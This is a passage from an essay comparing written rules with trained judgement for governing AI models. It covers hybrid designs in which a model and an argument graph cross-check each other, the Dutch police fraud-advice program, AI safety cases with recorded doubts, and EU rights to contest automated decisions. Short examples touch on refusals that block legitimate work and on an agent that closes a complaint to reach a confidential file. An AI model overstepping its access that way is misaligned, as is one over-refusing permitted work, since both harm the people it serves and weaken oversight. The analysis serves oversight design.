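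AI companies also differ over how much to write down. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, relies more on the model's judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models puts human control first and would require a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. The positions are partly compatible, because a model can use judgement within firm limits. They conflict when a rule clearly applies but seems to give the wrong result.

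The strongest argument for explicit rules is that people can see and correct them before anyone is harmed. A regulator can read the rule about sensitive information and check what it allows when a patient is in danger. She can't read a trained model's weights this way, and testing the model shows only how it handled the cases she tried. If she gets the rule changed, the change applies to everyone, and a program can list the earlier decisions it would alter. Retraining a model on her objection might fix the case, but possibly only in the wording she used. Rules outside the model also still apply when a user persuades the model to break them. This matters most for actions that are easy to recognise and hard to undo, such as deleting records or paying out money.

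Defenders of trained judgement can point to GRACE's own example, in which the therapy assistant obeyed its privacy rule and did nothing for a man who had said he would hurt himself. A competent person would have called for help without needing a rule about foreseeable harm. Jahn and colleagues themselves consider an exhaustive set of rules for therapy infeasible, so GRACE learns from an advisor's corrections. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that a system that follows a policy exactly is only as good as the policy, and that a vague or overly broad one could lead to automated censorship. Defenders of trained judgement can also argue that an agent that understood why the file was confidential would not close the complaint to gain access to it.

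GRACE and Safety Sentry both depend on written rules and a model's judgement. Some model still has to judge whether harm is "foreseeable" before GRACE's new rule can apply. Safety Sentry learned its judgement from examples that two language models labelled using a written policy, a list of fourteen patterns. Designers therefore have to choose which parts of a decision to fix in advance.

On the benchmarks, PL-Guard let through fewer unsafe answers than the model judge but refused more safe requests. A judge with stricter instructions might have done the same, so these results do not settle the dispute. A fairer test would be to adjust both systems until they refused the same number of safe requests, and then count the unsafe answers each let through.

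### A model that judges and a graph that checks

In a mixed design, the model reaches its own decision, and a program separately computes a verdict by applying fixed rules to an argument graph. If they agree, the assistant acts and stores the graph. If they disagree, or the graph leaves the question undecided, a person decides.

*Reasoning Alignment for Agentic AI* (Rienstra, van der Torre and Yu, 2025) describes a general pattern of this kind, in which two routes lead from the same input to a result and the route through argumentation explains the other. The paper proves that the routes always agree for one formal method of revising beliefs. No such proof exists for a language model, so designers would have to measure how often the two agree.

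The therapy case shows how the combination could help. After the patient's first message, a model with good judgement would choose to call for help, but the graph would require it to protect his location. This disagreement would expose the missing rule while there was still time to act, whereas in GRACE the advisor noticed it only after the assistant had done nothing. After the second message, the graph would be undecided, and a clinician could rank reporting above the patient's wish for all later cases. The designers would also need a default for when no clinician answers in time, which in this case should be to report.

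The benefit depends on whether the two checks make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests. Both approve only 0.25% if their mistakes are independent, but still 5% if both rely on the same misread message. The graph's facts should therefore come from records where possible, as *LEANGUARD* does, or from a different model. Adding the second check also blocks or delays more legitimate requests. If each check wrongly withholds approval from 5% of them, again independently, almost 10% end in a refusal or a wait for review.

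A good reason might still have no effect on the model's decision, as happened in Pattison and colleagues' tests. The designers could prevent this by requiring the model to output its remaining objection as an argument. The program would add that argument to the graph, the user could answer it, and a reviewer would settle any disputed premise. If the model gave no objection, the reviewer could overrule the model.

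## Argument graphs in institutional use

Since September 2019, the Dutch police website has run a program based on ASPIC+ that offers advice to people reporting online trade fraud. Most such reports concern fake web shops, or sellers on trading platforms who take the money and send nothing. According to *hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*, a Security Management article from the time of the launch, the police received 42,000 of these reports a year, and staff found no criminal offence in about 10,000 of them. In one case, dozens of customers reported a shop that had sold air conditioners during a heatwave and could not deliver them because its supplier in China had let it down. The shop had not set out to deceive its customers, so this was a breach of contract and not a crime.

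Many reports also lacked important facts. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, explains that analysts often had to contact people with further questions, which took a lot of time. She worked on the program with Floris Bex, AnneMarie Borg and Bas Testerink in a collaboration between the police and Utrecht University.

### Asking only what could change the answer

The person reporting the fraud first describes what happened in their own words. The program searches the text for word patterns that indicate facts, such as that the buyer has paid. The person then sees these facts and can correct them. After that, the program treats the facts as certain, so no argument can attack them.

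The program applies to these facts 43 defeasible rules based on the Dutch Criminal Code, which defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. The rules lead to seven possible outcomes, such as accepting the report, consulting an expert or treating the matter as a civil case. The police use grounded semantics because a cautious semantics suits an investigation.

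*Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified version of one rule. Buyers are normally victims of fraud if they paid, received nothing, waited long enough and were not dealing with a trusted web shop. If a woman writes that she ordered something from a web shop three months ago and it never came, the program knows that she waited and received nothing, but not whether she paid or whether the shop is trusted. It cannot yet build an argument for fraud, but rejecting her report now would be a mistake because her answers could still complete the argument.

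The program therefore checks whether the conclusion is stable, meaning that no further answer could change its status. Let K be the known facts and Q the facts that the program could still ask about. A conclusion c is stable if

status(c, K′) is the same for every consistent K′ with K ⊆ K′ ⊆ K ∪ Q

Each of the two open facts can turn out true, turn out false or remain unknown, so there are nine possible sets K′. Fraud is accepted in only one of them, where she paid and the shop is not trusted, so the conclusion is not stable and the program asks whether she paid. If she says no, fraud is not accepted in any of the three remaining sets. The conclusion is then stable, and the program does not need to ask about the shop. If she says yes, fraud is accepted in only one of the three remaining sets, so the program asks about the shop.

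A fact is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of answers that would make a conclusion stable. When several facts are relevant, the program asks about the one that comes first in an order chosen by experts. It stops when all seven outcomes are stable.

The real system's questions cover 15 facts, which gives 3¹⁵ combinations, or about 14 million. Ruling out impossible combinations leaves 5.4 million. The program uses an approximate method, which takes 1.7 milliseconds on average, instead of checking them all. The method sometimes misses that a conclusion is stable, which can lead to an unnecessary question, but it never labels a conclusion stable when an answer could still change it.

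Practical exact methods came only after the developers had built the program. Exact answers can take a very long time to compute in the worst case. Deciding stability is coNP-complete, since one set of answers is enough to disprove it but there may be exponentially many sets to search. Deciding relevance is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, like sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics. But on real-world cases without priorities, Odekerken and colleagues checked stability exactly in about 0.1 seconds, as fast as the approximate method. On large artificial cases without priorities, the exact method was faster. Checking whether one fact was relevant took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 seconds at most.

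The stability test could help an AI assistant with undecided cases. If some answer from the user could settle an undecided conclusion, the conclusion is unstable and the assistant should ask. If no answer could settle it, the conclusion is stable and somebody has to rank the conflicting arguments. The engineer's test attack would be a stable case if nothing he could say would settle the conflict between his need for the test and the risk to other companies.

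Asking only relevant questions also shows a dishonest user which facts matter. In the police system, an analyst examines the report afterwards, which limits this risk. An assistant that acted on the answers immediately would need to verify the important ones.

### Advice that people can ignore

If the program advises someone not to report, it gives a reason, for example that the shop is on a list of trusted shops. The developers wrote these explanations by hand, one for each minimal set of facts that makes a rejection stable, which was feasible because there were few such sets. The public sees a short text, not an argument graph, so the system's popularity does not show that lay people can read graphs.

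The *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register listed the program as in use as of November 2025. Users can always ignore its advice and file a report, and the police process every report, whatever the program's result. Users can also correct a fact, but they cannot dispute a rule within the program.

Odekerken reports that people have used the program more than 300,000 times and that its advice agrees with the analysts' decisions on about 85% of submitted reports. Analysts typically decide independently of the advice. Some disagreements arise because the analysts decide later and know more, for instance that the police have since classified the shop as fraudulent.

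The 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Before the launch, about 76% of reports involved an offence, according to figures in Security Management. A program that told everyone to report would have been right at about the same rate, although it could not have distinguished between the seven outcomes. The comparison is rough because some people follow the advice not to report and their cases never reach an analyst, so the 85% does not account for any wrong advice they received.

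Users rated the program 4.3 out of 5 on average in a poll shown as soon as they finished. At that point they knew how easy it was to use, but not whether the police would act on their report.

ALGOPOL (2021), a research project on algorithms in the police, studied how people respond when a program advises them not to report fraud. Originally, 72% of people who received this advice filed a report anyway. The researchers had found that explaining how the algorithm reached its decision had only a small positive effect, so one of them rewrote every negative decision to state why the case was not fraud, for example because the buyer had not waited long enough. Persuading more people helps only when the advice is right, because a better explanation of wrong advice could discourage more victims from reporting.

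### The cost of maintaining rules

The developers wrote the rules with experts from the police's national centre for online trade fraud and from the Dutch Public Prosecution Service. Odekerken calls the project a multi-year effort. The developers had also tried machine learning, but it did not account for missing information, and its advice was hard to explain. They had no good training data either, because analysts had often lacked time to ask all the relevant questions.

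The developers identified the rules for fraud fairly easily but found it harder to decide where the counterarguments belonged. This became clear when they extended the system to attempted fraud, where the buyer becomes suspicious and does not pay. For completed fraud, the police want buyers to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date, so not having waited is a reason to reject the report. That reason also blocks reports of attempted fraud if it attacks the conclusion that the report should be accepted, but not if it attacks only the conclusion that a completed fraud took place. Experts without training in logic found such consequences hard to foresee.

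The developers responded with an interface that shows how adding or removing a fact changes the conclusions. They also gave the experts sets of example facts, asked them for the right decision in each, and revised the rules accordingly. An AI company could do the same with borderline requests.

The police theory also uses a simplified formalism. It has no strict rules, partly because police staff could not be expected to check that such rules satisfy the rationality postulates. All its attacks are rebuttals, so it does not need undercuts. These simplifications make the system easier to maintain, but other policies may need undercuts, as the nurse's example did.

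Even in this simpler form, the system depends on specialists. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023), Odekerken describes a planned to-do list for police officers and says police experts should be able to update its rules themselves. She treats this as an open challenge, and in her thesis she still expects experts to find it difficult without a suitable tool. An AI assistant's policy covers far more subjects than online trade fraud, and people would try to exploit its gaps, so it would probably need more rules and more frequent changes.

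### When the decision affects someone else

A second police system helps analysts decide whether a web shop is fraudulent. This decision affects the shop more than advice to a buyer does, because the police have fraudulent shops taken offline. The program collects information from the shop's website and uses an argument graph to work out which warning signs are present. It then compares these signs with those of shops that analysts have already classified.

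For example, the program may find what looks like a quality mark on a shop's website, find that the shop is not registered with the organisation behind the mark, and conclude that the logo is fake. An analyst who sees that the image is not a quality mark can enter this, and the warning sign is then rejected in the graph. The program also lists missing facts that could change its advice, such as whether payments go to a foreign bank account. An analyst can check this by making a payment. Odekerken wants analysts to take an active part because people who rely on a program too much may stop noticing its mistakes.

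The analyst can contest the result, but a shop owner has much less information for doing so. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) uses an adjusted version of the web shop system as its example, partly because the police cannot publish the real one. Secrecy may stop fraudsters from adapting to the rules, but it also prevents honest owners from finding a mistaken rule. An AI company would face the same choice about whether to publish its rules on cyberattacks.

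### Safety cases and recorded doubts

Before an institution uses a system, it may want a safety case, which is an argument that the whole system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims and supports these with evidence. Engineers have long used safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and some AI researchers now propose them for the most capable models.

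A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of a safety case, and works much like an attack in an argument graph. Suppose a company argues that its model cannot help with serious cyberattacks because it failed a set of hacking tests. One defeater might be that the results were recorded incorrectly, which resembles undermining. If the model helped with a serious cyberattack outside the tests, that would contradict the conclusion, as a rebuttal does. Doubt about whether the testers used good enough prompts resembles an undercut, because the model may still be harmless but its failures no longer show that it is. If new tests with better prompts produce the same result, they defeat this doubt and reinstate the inference from the failed tests to the conclusion.

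A program could work out which claims an unanswered defeater affects, but not whether the new prompts were good enough or whether the tests resembled real attacks. People usually carry out the assessment, partly because it consists mostly of such judgements and partly because some doubts always remain. Under grounded semantics, an unanswered minor doubt would defeat the main claim just as a serious one would, unless the designers added priorities or scores. Human assessors can instead decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

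Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Developers record each doubt and how they resolved it, and separately assess the doubts they could not resolve. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what a case about hacking could look like. The template starts from ways a model could cause harm, derives test tasks from them and connects the results to the main claim. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a case of this kind in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They found it hard to quantify their confidence, but trying to do so helped improve the case. They also proposed a way to choose which defeaters to investigate first.

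The main criticism is that safety cases invite confirmation bias. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, 14 people died when a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan. The official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe had undermined its safety case.

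Supporters of Assurance 2.0 accept that human judgement is prone to this bias, but reply that sceptical discussion is the best protection. Recording defeaters keeps that discussion available to later reviewers. This is a good reply if somebody has a reason to find serious doubts. But a company that writes its own defeaters can choose ones it knows how to answer, and the resulting record may look thorough. Outside reviewers should therefore be able to add defeaters, and the company should not decide when a defeater has been answered.

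### What the law lets people contest

As Leofante and colleagues point out, contestability is already a legal requirement in some places. Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a right "to contest the decision". This right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data, have legal or similarly significant effects, and rely on a contract or the person's explicit consent. The person can also demand human intervention and state their point of view.

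In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice clarified what explanation people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her too low. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the relevant authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

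A graph that actually produced the decision could be the basis of such an explanation, though somebody would have to shorten a large graph. But the law does not require argument graphs. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. That could help her find a factual error, but it would be less useful for challenging an unfair rule.

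Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 covers some cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not, because it can apply even when a human made the final decision, but it gives no right to have the decision changed. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that define them, so anyone relying on Article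 86 should check the latest version of the Act.

Neither article normally covers a chatbot's refusal to answer. The engineer whose security work stopped and the tenant who wanted to open her lock were both inconvenienced, but neither lost a legal right or anything comparable to a loan. A general chatbot is also not usually a high-risk system under the Act. That would change if a bank let a chatbot reject loan applications. For most refusals, though, the company decides whether users can contest them.

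### What is missing without a comparison group

The Dutch system shows that an institution can run an argument-based program for years and that its calculations are fast enough, but not that the argument graph improved decisions. The Algorithm Register states that the police need fewer follow-up questions, but a longer web form might have achieved the same. The police could randomly assign people to the program or to a fixed form that asks about all 15 facts, and compare how often analysts needed more information, how long people took, and how many victims gave up. Explanations need a similar trial, since the share of people who follow advice can also change when the cases change.

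Safety cases are harder to evaluate because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare. If 20 AI systems with safety cases cause no catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% per system at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a much longer record without a catastrophe would not show that the safety cases were responsible, because the systems might have been safe without them. A more practical experiment would give two groups of reviewers safety cases with known flaws, one group with recorded defeaters and the other without, and count how many flaws each group found.

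Users choose which decisions to appeal, so appealed decisions may not be representative of all decisions. If a company reverses 40% of the refusals that users contest, the share of all its refusals that were wrong may still be different, because people with good grounds or more time may be more likely to appeal. The reversal rate also doesn't measure how often the company wrongly permits requests, since users seldom contest permissions. To estimate either error rate, the company would have to review a random sample of all its decisions.
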